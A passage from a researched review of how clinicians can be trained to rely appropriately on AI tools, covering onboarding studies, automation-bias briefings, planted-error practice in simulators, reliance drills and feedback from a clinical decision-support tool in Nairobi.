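| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Full course | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Full course and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Shortened course | 80.4% | – |

On traffic lights, the full course raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons; the paper's introduction gives 5.2%). People also answered in 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8, and chose the AI's answer on 25.5% of photographs instead of 16.5%. Using the AI more often can hardly explain the gain by itself, because people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time. Participants had probably become better at choosing when to use the AI, or at reading blurred photographs, which they had practised in the lessons.

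On the multiple-choice questions, the course made no difference. People who saw only the recommendations scored 5.2 points lower than those without them and took about six seconds longer per question. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* presents this harm as a general result and quotes Mozannar's explanation that recommendations seem to confuse people, who also dislike being told what to do. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.10), and in the traffic-light task the group with only recommendations scored higher than the group without them.

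### Did people learn the rules?

The descriptions in the traffic-light course make it doubtful that the rules produced the gain. One of the ten regions was described as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage". That description fits almost any road photograph, and most of the others were nearly as vague.

The regions may also have been inaccurate. In a separate test, Mozannar and colleagues simulated an AI and people with known strengths and weaknesses, then checked how well the algorithm could identify those strengths and weaknesses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.02 for the road photographs and 0.17 for the examination questions, on which the course failed to help.

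Mozannar and colleagues argue that the traffic-light gain did not come only from familiarity with the task, because the shortened course produced no significant improvement. But the full course beat the shortened one by only 2.2 points, with a margin of error of nearly four points, so much of the benefit could have come from practising with feedback, regardless of what the rules were.

### Why the course failed on examination questions

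With traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so it was worth ignoring the AI even where it was only slightly weak. On the multiple-choice questions, the AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone. As with the portable films, knowing where the AI is weak helps little if people's own answers are no better there.

Mozannar and colleagues also point out that some of GPT-3.5's explanations included a statement that the question lacked the information needed to answer it, so people already had a reason to be careful. People working with GPT-3.5 were slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 alone even without the lessons.

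Poor descriptions are another possible explanation. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, first checked that GPT-3.5 had weak subjects that people could learn. Two subjects accounted for 37% of its errors on health questions, and it got at least a third of the questions on each subject wrong. The researchers then tested how well different methods described the known weak subjects, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Mozannar and colleagues' method scored 2.4 for mathematics and 2.7 for health. A method that gave a newer language model all the wrongly answered questions and asked what they had in common scored 4.5 for mathematics and 3.5 for health.

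Stringham and colleagues also suspected that team accuracy was the wrong measure, since people can recognise a likely AI error without being able to correct it. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI on each of 20 questions, before and after learning the descriptions from the 2023 study. Eighteen became better at predicting where the AI would fail. However, the questions were the same both times and there was no untaught group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again.

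The share of correct predictions also fell sharply in some subjects, which the average does not show. It fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for questions about machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. A clinician who made the same mistake would start rejecting good advice on cases where the tool was reliable.

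### What the method would need in medicine

The records of reliance would have to come from the clinicians who will take the course, because people with different skills need different rules. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied volunteers who judged whether blood was flowing in vessels of mouse brains, first alone and then with a simulated AI. Novices improved with the AI's advice but did not become as accurate as the AI. The most skilled volunteers could usually tell when to follow the AI's advice. Results varied most among volunteers who were about as accurate as the AI, and its advice made some of them worse.

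Teaching a tool's weak cases also helps only if clinicians and the tool fail on different cases. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* provides a little evidence that they do. On 30 mammograms, the AI did poorly on seven cases and most of the radiologists were wrong on six, but only one case was in both groups. These are too few cases to show whether the ones where the AI and radiologists differed form teachable groups.

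Finding such groups takes many labelled cases, and MIT News reports that Mozannar considers the amount of data the method's biggest limitation. In the traffic-light study, the researchers had people's answers and reliance for only 400 photographs. They trained a model on these to predict how people would behave on the rest, so the algorithm worked largely with predicted behaviour.

A hospital with 400 labelled X-rays would have only 24 in a region the size of the skin-fold group, too few for a precise estimate of the tool's accuracy. The algorithm also compares many candidate regions and picks the one with the largest apparent gain, and part of that gain will usually be luck. The hospital would therefore have to check each rule on X-rays that the algorithm had not used. It would also need radiologists to read some X-rays without the tool.

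Algorithms can already find some groups of medical images on which an AI tool performs poorly. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) tests whether an algorithm can identify faults deliberately trained into chest X-ray classifiers. One classifier had learned to associate tubes and other devices with the absence of a collapsed lung. The algorithm searched for clusters of errors, then for words unusually common in the records of those cases. It consistently found words such as "tube" and "line".

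The algorithm performed poorly when the fault came from wrong labels in the training data, where only half of its versions beat a simple comparison method. Weak cases made up 20% of each test set, and results for this type of fault improved when Liu and colleagues raised the share to 30%, but a real weakness may affect far fewer patients. The distinctive words that the algorithm finds can also mislead. For a classifier with a fault on frontal X-rays, the word was "portable", because bedside machines usually take frontal images. A clinician who learned to distrust portable films would miss the same fault on other frontal films.

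Clinicians can use a rule about a tool's weak cases only if they can recognise those cases before they know the answer. The card in the traffic-light study listed the AI's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none, so people had to decide whether a photograph contained a traffic light before they could tell which figure applied. The rule "the tool misses small collapses" has the same flaw, although it can still prompt clinicians to look more closely at films the tool has left unmarked.

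Some groups of patients who share a medical condition are easy to recognise. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease, a diagnosis that a radiologist can usually find in the patient's record. At least five radiologists disagreed with the tool on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76. A single radiologist who disagrees with the tool might be right less often. In *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer*, a radiologist reviewed a tool's false alarms and traced many to the shadows of nipples, shoulder blades and blood vessels seen end-on.

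People identified both of these weaknesses without an algorithm. An algorithm would be most useful for finding combinations of features that nobody had thought to check, but these may also be the hardest to describe and recognise.

The software would also have to stay the same long enough to make the course worthwhile. If an update corrected the skin-fold error, radiologists who had learned the old rule would go on rejecting answers that were now right. The hospital could run the new version on its stored X-rays overnight, but it would need new records of how radiologists used that version.

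### Clinical tests

Searches of medical and computer science papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of algorithm-built onboarding with clinicians, though the searches were not exhaustive. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, identifies four commonly studied factors with clear effects, and onboarding is not one of them. The four are clinicians' attitudes to AI, their expertise, whether the AI is correct and whether it explains its output.

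The closest study found was *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), which compared trainees who used an AI system to learn prenatal diagnosis of cleft lip and palate with trainees who learned by traditional methods. The training did not cover the system's own weak cases. In a separate part of the study, three junior radiologists followed the system's wrong advice only 9.8% of the time on average, so a course on its weak cases would have few such errors to prevent.

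David Sontag, the senior researcher on the 2023 study, told MIT News that doctors might one day have to complete similar training before using AI for treatment decisions. A trial could test whether the algorithm is worth the effort by randomly assigning radiologists to learn its rules, study a short list of weak cases written by an experienced colleague, or practice on cases with feedback but no rules.

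## Practising with a tool that makes mistakes

A radiologist can learn that a tool misses small lung collapses by being told so by a teacher, or by missing one while practising with the tool and finding out afterwards. In the second method, called failure exposure, learners encounter real or planted errors by the system and then learn that they were errors. Psychologists have compared this method with plain warnings, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms and mostly with students. People who had encountered an error in training behaved differently from those who had only heard about it, but the difference was limited to errors of the same kind.

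### Briefings about automation bias

A briefing costs far less than a simulation, so it makes sense to check first how much a briefing can do. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two experiments with a simple flight simulator. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

In the first experiment, half of the 80 students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, they still followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong recommendations and missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce. Students without the aid missed an average of only 0.18 of the same six events.

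These students underrated the aid on average. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate afterwards was 81%. They still relied on it too much, so they would have learned little from another reminder that it was fallible. Students who thought it had given more wrong recommendations made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). But they gave their estimates at the end, and anyone who had caught more of the aid's errors would naturally have counted more.

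The second experiment tested three briefings on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. All three briefings told students that the aid was imperfect. One said that they could check its recommendations against the gauges and map, and another said that they must. The third also required checking, and it warned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and explained how to avoid them.

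| Briefing | Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

Skitka reports that the group with the explanation made significantly fewer commission errors than each of the others. Given the spread of the scores, only the comparison with the first briefing is convincing. If the 96 individuals and pairs were divided equally, the gap of 1.25 errors between the first and third briefings has a margin of error of about 0.8. The gap of 0.72 between the second and third has a margin of about 0.95, so the explanation may have added little to the instruction to check. Even the best-briefed students followed 43% of the wrong recommendations.

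None of the briefings reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that nothing reminds people of the briefing when the aid misses an event. A recommendation can prompt them to check the gauge, but to catch a missed event they have to keep checking the gauges while nothing seems to be happening and the joystick task demands their attention.

Published summaries of this work differ on which error the training reduced. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal article, reports fewer commission errors, while a 1998 conference abstract reports fewer omission errors. The NASA report, which contains the group averages and statistical tests, matches the journal article. The conference abstract probably swapped the two terms or described an earlier analysis, so the later result is the one to use.

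The briefing did not work on professionals. *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001) describes a similar experiment with 48 pilots in a simulated cockpit, in which neither training about automation bias nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation's information had any effect. Pilots may have firmer habits than students, and they may have heard such warnings before. The experiment could also easily have missed a benefit as large as the students', because the pilots flew in two-person crews, which left only 24 crews to divide among the conditions.

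Mosier also reports that after a false engine-fire warning, pilots remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. This "phantom memory" was already known from pilots flying alone. It is a problem for any training that relies on people reflecting on their own mistakes. A physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis may sincerely remember that the patient's findings supported it, so a teacher needs a record of what was on the screen and what the physician looked at.

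### Warned of missed alarms, or exposed to them

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology directly compared warning people about an aid's mistakes with exposing them to those mistakes. Their 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which valves could leak or jam and sensors could fail. An automated aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps to deal with it. The student then ordered the repair.

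The operators could check everything themselves, using tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the last four minutes. Each reading appeared only after a mouse click and vanished after ten seconds, so the researchers could count how often the operators looked at each one. The operators also had to write down one reading every minute and respond quickly to a symbol that appeared at random, which gave them a reason to leave the monitoring to the aid.

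Everyone spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they learned to use the aid. The researchers warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. During an hour of practice with ten faults, the aid detected all ten for one group but missed two for the other. Operators in the second group listed the faults they noticed, and the experimenter reviewed the list with them every 20 minutes so that they learned of any miss they had overlooked.

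The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

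The groups were tiny. The percentages for the first missed fault are consistent with 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other, so the 62-point difference has a margin of error of about 34 points either way. Even a difference of about 28 points would be large for an hour of practice. Exposed operators also took nearly five more readings a minute, which would add about 460 checks over 100 quiet minutes.

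Moray's argument about reasonable checking explains part of the difference. A person with no initial idea of how often the aid misses faults can estimate the rate with a simple rule:

estimated miss rate = (misses seen + 1) ÷ (faults seen + 2)

Before the first missed fault in the test, everyone had seen 19 faults. The warned group had seen the aid miss none of them, which gives an estimated miss rate of 1/21, or 5%. The exposed group had seen it miss two, which gives 3/21, or 14%. Practice had given the exposed operators a more accurate picture of the aid, so they had good reason to watch more closely.

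The two groups did about equally well on the second miss, which counting does not fully explain. If the warned operators eventually realised that they had overlooked the tenth fault, the same rule would put their estimate at 8% before the second miss and the exposed group's at 17%. One failure during the test apparently helped the warned operators as much as two failures during practice had helped the exposed group. The second missed fault was probably not just easier to notice, since the exposed group overlooked both equally often.

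Trainees thus learned during training what they would otherwise have learned from the first real failure. That is a substantial benefit in medicine, where the first failure may harm a patient. A clinician may also not learn from that failure, because a cancer missed by both the tool and the radiologist can take months or years to be discovered. In the simulator, by contrast, a neglected fault pushed the cabin's oxygen or pressure out of range within minutes.

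### People learn which function fails

Exposure to missed faults did not help operators catch the false diagnosis at the end of the test. About 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, and the proportion was almost the same in both groups. While the aid was still working correctly, both groups had checked about 60% of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis. Two missed alarms had taught operators to watch the system when the aid gave no alarm, but not to question its diagnoses.

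Bahner and colleagues describe a companion experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that produced the reverse pattern. Operators who received false diagnoses from the aid during practice later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than operators who had only received a warning. In an exploratory analysis, they did not check the system any more often while the aid was silent.

| Errors met in practice | Checking while the aid is silent | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
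|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | Increased | Unchanged |
| False diagnoses | Unchanged | Increased |

People seem to judge separately how far to trust each function of a system, which Lee and See describe as specificity. This is reasonable here because a person who has seen only the alarm fail has no direct evidence against the diagnoses. However, Bahner and colleagues cite earlier work by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread from one function to others. The Berlin pattern is also based on two small studies, one of which examined the silent periods only as an afterthought.

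A larger process-control experiment supports the concern about narrow training. Its 45 participants practised for three and a half hours with one of three versions of an aid, which either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, all participants met both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, those who had practised with the version that missed faults showed very high automation bias. They may have concluded that the aid sometimes missed faults but could be trusted whenever it raised an alarm.

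In that experiment, automation bias also caused more errors after misdiagnoses than after misses. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test. In another simulation, people took longer and became slightly less accurate when an aid suddenly failed to appear, but suddenly wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Training that uses only missed findings, the simplest error to plant, therefore leaves out wrong advice, which does more damage.

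A trainer who follows these results would plant at least one error in each function that clinicians use. For example, if clinicians used a tool to mark lung nodules on CT scans, score how likely each nodule is to be cancer and measure how much it has grown since the last scan, that would mean at least three errors, one in each function.

| Function | Planted error | What the learner practises |
|---|---|---|
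| Marking nodules | Leaves a real nodule unmarked | Searching the whole lung, including unmarked areas |
| Marking nodules | Marks a blood vessel | Following the shape through neighbouring images |
| Scoring cancer risk | Gives a cancer a low score | Judging the nodule's edge and density before looking at the score |
| Measuring growth | Measures a different nodule on the earlier scan | Confirming that both measurements are of the same nodule |

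If a session plants only unmarked nodules, radiologists might learn to search carefully but still believe whatever score the tool gives the nodules it marks. The list of errors to practise on would be much longer for an LLM, which can leave out a diagnosis, invent a finding, recommend the wrong dose or cite a paper that does not exist. Nobody has tested whether clinicians who catch an invented reference become more careful about doses, though the Berlin results suggest that they might not.

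### Does this contradict the 2010 review?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, whether in novices or experts, individuals or teams. Manzey co-wrote both this review and the earlier papers on the Berlin experiments. The review's conclusion is compatible with the Berlin results if "prevent" means "eliminate". Two of the 11 exposed operators still overlooked each missed fault, and the students who received the fullest briefing in Skitka's experiment still followed more than two in six wrong recommendations.

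The review's verdict would be too strong if it meant that training makes no difference. Exposure to failures greatly reduced omission errors at the aid's first miss, and a briefing reduced commission errors among students. The review's other conclusion, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, fits the Berlin results well. The warned group had as much practice as the exposed group, but with an aid that never failed. Such practice may teach people that checking is a waste of time.

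The verdict is best supported for commission errors. Bahner and colleagues say the benefit in the companion experiment was more thorough checking, and do not report that fewer people followed a false diagnosis. More checking should help to some extent. In their own experiment, operators who rejected the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who accepted it. But these were different people, and those who checked more may also have understood the system better.

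About 20% of those who accepted the false diagnosis, probably three people, had looked at every reading needed to disprove it. Training that only makes people look more often would not have helped them, because they needed to recognise that the readings were inconsistent with the diagnosis. The mammography readers in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study may have had the same problem, since the way they looked at the images changed very little when the tool missed a cancer. A useful exercise for such readers would pause after the error and have them identify which finding the tool's answer fails to explain.

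### Exposure can also teach the wrong lesson

Showing learners a tool's errors works only if they find out that these are errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers learned to classify simulated tissue samples by their proportion of dark and light cells. One group then classified 60 samples with recommendations from a fictitious AI. The recommendations were right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark cells. Although the volunteers could check the recommendations against the cells they saw, many adopted the AI's mistake and kept making it after the recommendations stopped.

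These volunteers saw ten errors, five times as many as the Berlin operators, but they adopted the error instead of learning to catch it. An experimenter reviewed the Berlin operators' records after each practice period. A hospital that simply lets new staff work with an imperfect tool is more like the tissue experiment, especially if nobody reviews the cases later.

Exposure to errors may also make people reject good advice. He, Bharos and Gadiraju saw reliance fall after their debugging exercise, and Bahner and colleagues cite studies in which even a single failure sharply reduced trust. The Berlin experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem, because an operator who doubted a correct diagnosis could check the readings with a few clicks, confirm it and order the repair.

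A radiologist who doubts a tool's mark on a scan can look again, but may still misjudge it and dismiss a real nodule. Exposing clinicians to a tool's errors is therefore safest when they can confirm the errors with certainty, as with an invented reference, a dose that differs from the formulary or a measurement from the wrong scan. For errors of judgement, practice has to include cases where the tool is right and the learner's first impression is wrong.

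Another difficulty is deciding how many errors to include in practice. With a tool that errs on 1 case in 200, a session of 60 ordinary cases would have a 74% chance of including no errors. Trainers therefore have to plant some, but planting six in 60 would suggest to learners an error rate 20 times the real one. Trainers can give the true rate at the end, but correcting learners' estimates may not change their behaviour, since Skitka's students over-relied on their aid even though they underrated it. It might help more to finish with a run of cases at close to the tool's usual accuracy, so that learners practise staying alert when errors are rare.

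### Practice with AI errors in medicine

Medical educators have begun to recommend this kind of practice. *The Real Risk*, a medical educator's commentary from Virginia Tech Carilion, discusses an article on generative AI in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*. According to the commentary, generic warnings do not prevent automation bias because over-trust causes it, and trainees should practise questioning AI output as well as using it. BMJ Group notes that the article is an editorial by academics at the University of Missouri, so it is an opinion about training, not a test of it. The criticism of generic warnings is consistent with the pilots' results and with the weak effect of telling students that they must check.

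The 2026 exercise for second-year medical students, introduced earlier, is the nearest thing to such practice with published results. After the lecture, 185 students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case in the web application, consulted its chatbot and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced them. The researchers scored both rankings against criteria set in advance.

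Average accuracy rose after students consulted the AI. Scores improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and did not change for 94. Among students whose scores changed, more than a quarter did worse. Students with low initial scores improved the most, but some of this improvement would be expected even if the advice were useless, because they had more room to improve and some had been unlucky the first time.

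Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* takes this as a sign that students could not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, but the ratings do not quite show that. A student who moved the right diagnosis down the list because of the chatbot, and then rated the chatbot as influential, was correct. To test whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have had to ask students whether the AI had improved their ranking.

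The exercise had no control group. Every student heard the lecture and used the chatbot, so the results cannot show whether the lecture protected anyone or whether students would have done equally well on a second attempt without AI. The scores record whether a ranking improved, not whether the advice behind the change was right, so they do not show how often students rejected wrong advice. Each student worked on only one case, so the exercise could not test whether the experience made them more careful the next time.

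Its format could still support good failure exposure. Because the application stores both rankings, a teacher could show each of the 26 students the diagnosis they had before the chatbot persuaded them to change it. The researchers recommend combining coursework and AI cases with a faculty-led debriefing. This debriefing would have to serve the same purpose as the experimenter's feedback in Berlin. A second case with a planted error could test whether it had worked.

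The order of the steps probably matters for learning as well as for measurement. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares two studies of medical students learning with AI. In one, supervised students worked through cases with AI support as part of a real diagnostic workflow. In the other, which resembled test preparation, LLM output brought no benefit even after experts had verified it. Ong and colleagues warn that fluent, ready-made answers can leave learners with shallower knowledge. A student who reads the AI's answer first may also be unable to find its error, because they never worked out what the answer should have been.

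Researchers have mainly used planted AI errors to test qualified clinicians, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Neither study examined whether encountering those errors helped participants catch later ones. Searches for simulations that used planted AI errors to train residents or nurses were not exhaustive, but found none with a control group.

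The mammography experiment could easily become a training study. A second group could start with ten practice cases in which two of the AI's suggestions were wrong, instead of the ten correct suggestions, and see the right answer after each case. Both groups could then read the same 40 mammograms. Practice cases for an LLM would need errors written as fluently as its correct answers, because clumsy errors would be too easy to spot. Sánchez considers it plausible, though untested, that confident wording leads people to overestimate an LLM's reliability.

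A trial would need at least three groups of residents to find out whether the effect of exposure to errors is as specific in medicine as it was in Berlin. All would receive the same warning and practise on 60 CT scans with the invented nodule tool. The tool would make no errors for the first group and leave six nodules unmarked for the second. For the third, it would leave two nodules unmarked, mark two blood vessels as nodules and give two cancers a low risk score. If residents learn only which function fails, the second group should later catch more unmarked nodules than the first but accept just as many wrong risk scores.

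The researchers would have to decide in advance how to count the errors in the test. In Berlin, the exposed group's advantage had almost vanished by the second missed fault, because the other group had learned from the first. If a similar test had contained ten missed faults, and both groups had continued at their rates for the second, the averages would have been 28% and 18%, a gap of ten points compared with 62 at the first failure. Residents would learn less during a test that withheld the right answers until the end, but the researchers should still analyse the first error that each resident meets separately.

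## Feedback during use, and retraining when the tool changes

After practicing with planted errors, residents may use a tool that is right for weeks, and each uneventful case gives them a little more reason to check less. Clinicians also lose skills and vendors change their software, so the training can stop matching the clinician's abilities or the tool's behavior.

### How trust changes with experience

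Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied such changes in the life-support simulator that the Berlin group had used before. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students worked with an aid that diagnosed each fault and, once the student confirmed the diagnosis, dealt with the fault automatically. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Half of the students had already encountered one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

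| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed the final error, no earlier error | Followed the final error, one earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 9 of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis when it was the first they had seen, compared with 2 of 44 when it was the second. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

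A single failure also affected trust more than a single success did. Students' trust ratings fell sharply after the early error and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Some of this imbalance is reasonable. Under the rule given earlier for estimating a miss rate, 20 successes with no failures give an estimated error rate of 1/22, or 4.5%. One failure raises the estimate to 2/23, or 8.7%, and it takes 21 more successes to bring it back to 4.5%. If the failure came after 200 successes, it would take 201 more to return to the earlier estimate.

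The evidence that a long error-free run reduces checking is weaker. Students who had not encountered an early error looked at 92.0% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 97.4% for those who had. But neither group's checking fell significantly over the two-hour session, and errors were no more common after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, which may simply have been efficient. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work these effects develop over months or years. Clinicians' checking may well decline over that time, but a two-hour session is too short to show it.

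People can also open the relevant information without taking it in. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. A hospital that logs only which images its radiologists open therefore can't tell whether they checked them carefully.

### Supplying the missing feedback

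In the simulator, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. Clinicians often get no such signal. A radiologist who wrongly accepts a tool's mark on a mammogram will usually find out, because the biopsy shows healthy tissue. But if the radiologist and the tool both miss a cancer, the radiologist may not find out for years. In ordinary work, radiologists therefore learn about a tool's false alarms much faster than about its misses.

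A hospital could supply some of this feedback by logging disagreements between clinicians and the tool. For each one, it would record the clinician's own reading, the tool's answer and the final decision, and later add the result of the biopsy, repeat scan or operation. Suppose a radiologist and the hypothetical tool for collapsed lungs disagree on 100 films, and follow-up shows who was right.

| Films | Disagreements | Radiologist right | Tool right |
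|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70 | 16 | 54 |
| Portable | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The upper rows show that the radiologist should defer to the tool more often, but only on standard films. The bottom row alone would suggest doing so on all films, so a local audit should report results by patient group, as a good accuracy sheet does. The audit also shows the radiologist how their own readings compare with the tool's on the films where the choice between them matters, information that no accuracy sheet contains. The radiologist's 80% on portable films has a margin of error of about 14 points, though, because it is based on only 30 films.

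A log of disagreements leaves out every case in which the clinician and the tool made the same mistake, including cases in which the clinician accepted the tool's wrong answer. To find these, the hospital would also have to follow up a random sample of agreements. It would have to look for outcomes among patients who had no further tests too, because otherwise the log would again contain mostly false alarms.

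Sánchez suggests a measure that is easier to collect, the rate at which clinicians override the tool, but says that it still needs validation. The override rate is hard to interpret without data on outcomes, because a falling rate could mean that clinicians have learned where the tool is reliable or that they have stopped checking.

### Reliance drills

It can take years to learn from patient outcomes whether an AI tool's advice was right, but when an error is planted, the correct answer is known at once. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations occasionally worsen an AI system's advice on purpose and check whether staff notice. It compares these drills to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own employees fake scam emails. An investigator can edit the advice by hand or instruct an LLM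 to mislead. In one example, GPT-4o Mini was told to mislead and attributed a widely split second heart sound to a narrowed aortic valve. Without that instruction, it typically gave the correct answer, a hole between the heart's upper chambers.

By their definition, people are over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone, so the planted mistake has to be one the clinician could catch. For doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients' emails, it might be advice that would harm the patient. A clinician who misses the mistake would get a warning, and one who keeps missing such mistakes would take a course on staying vigilant.

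Drills test clinicians during ordinary work, when they aren't expecting a test, and give them a failure to learn from when real ones are rare or go unnoticed. A radiologist who reads 1,000 films a month with a tool that errs on 1 in 200 will meet about five real errors and may recognise none of them. One planted error a month, explained immediately afterwards, would raise the total only to six. In Berlin, one early failure kept checking high for two hours, but nobody knows whether the effect would last a month.

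A doctor who fails a drill could harm a real patient. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers keep drills away from emergencies, that some doctors be able to suspend drills, and that drills take place in a separate training environment wherever the risk is too high. But moving a drill there removes the surprise. For image reading, a hospital could instead slip an archived film, from a patient already treated, into the day's list. This would take the radiologist a few minutes but put nobody's care at risk.

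Deception is harder to deal with. Staff who know that their employer sometimes falsifies the tool's output may feel they could be tricked at any moment, and Hunter and colleagues warn of anxiety and low morale. Some staff might switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. A hospital could announce the programme in advance without giving dates, and debrief staff after each drill, which Hunter and colleagues recommend. Keeping the results out of performance reviews would also help, because people who fear punishment for accepting a planted error have good reason to reject anything doubtful.

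Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills might make people under-rely on AI, but the scoring makes this problem worse than they suggest. A drill contains only wrong advice, so a clinician who rejects everything passes every time. Hospitals should therefore report drill results alongside how often the same clinicians reject correct advice. A single result is also weak evidence about an individual, since someone who accepts 30% of wrong advice still has a 34% chance of passing three drills in a row.

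### What clinicians in Nairobi learned from an AI system

Clinicians can also get feedback from the AI itself. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied AI Consult, a GPT-4o-based tool that reads the patient's record while the clinician works. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can then keep their decision. Penda Health, which runs the clinics in the study, randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The software ran silently for the others, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

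Over 11 weeks, the share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among those without it. Clinicians had apparently learned to avoid problems before any alert appeared. Some of the drop may have come from better record-keeping, because missing vital signs triggered a red alert, but first alerts about treatment also became less common. Independent physicians who reviewed the records without knowing who had the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group during the main study period.

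At first, clinicians who could see the alerts often did not act on them, and 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then began coaching. Colleagues who used the tool well explained its strengths and limits, and each clinician received their own rate of unresolved red alerts and how it ranked against their peers' rates. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. The same group had both the tool and the coaching, so the study can't separate their effects.

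Showing clinicians that they rank near the bottom evidently does not work for everyone. Among those who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate of unresolved alerts rose again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians were disengaged. A high rate could also mean that a clinician had read the alerts and disagreed with them, so a coach would need to look at the cases before deciding what was wrong.

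Some of that disagreement would have been justified. Reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with the diagnosis alert still red, and in 21% of those that ended with it green. These figures are rough because the reviewers often disagreed with each other. Still, a clinician who satisfied every red alert and trusted every green one would have had a perfect score from Penda while missing the errors in visits with green alerts. The feedback rewarded clinicians for acting on alerts but did not measure whether they could tell good alerts from bad.

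Clinicians' own ratings of the advice do not fill this gap. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier version of the tool that gave advice only on request. Over eight months, its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits, and clinicians reported growing confidence in it. They rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But clinicians who rate advice during a visit can only report whether it seemed useful, because they don't yet know how the patient will fare. Obong'o and colleagues also warn that overconfident clinicians may not ask for advice when they need it.

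### Learning medicine and learning when to trust the tool

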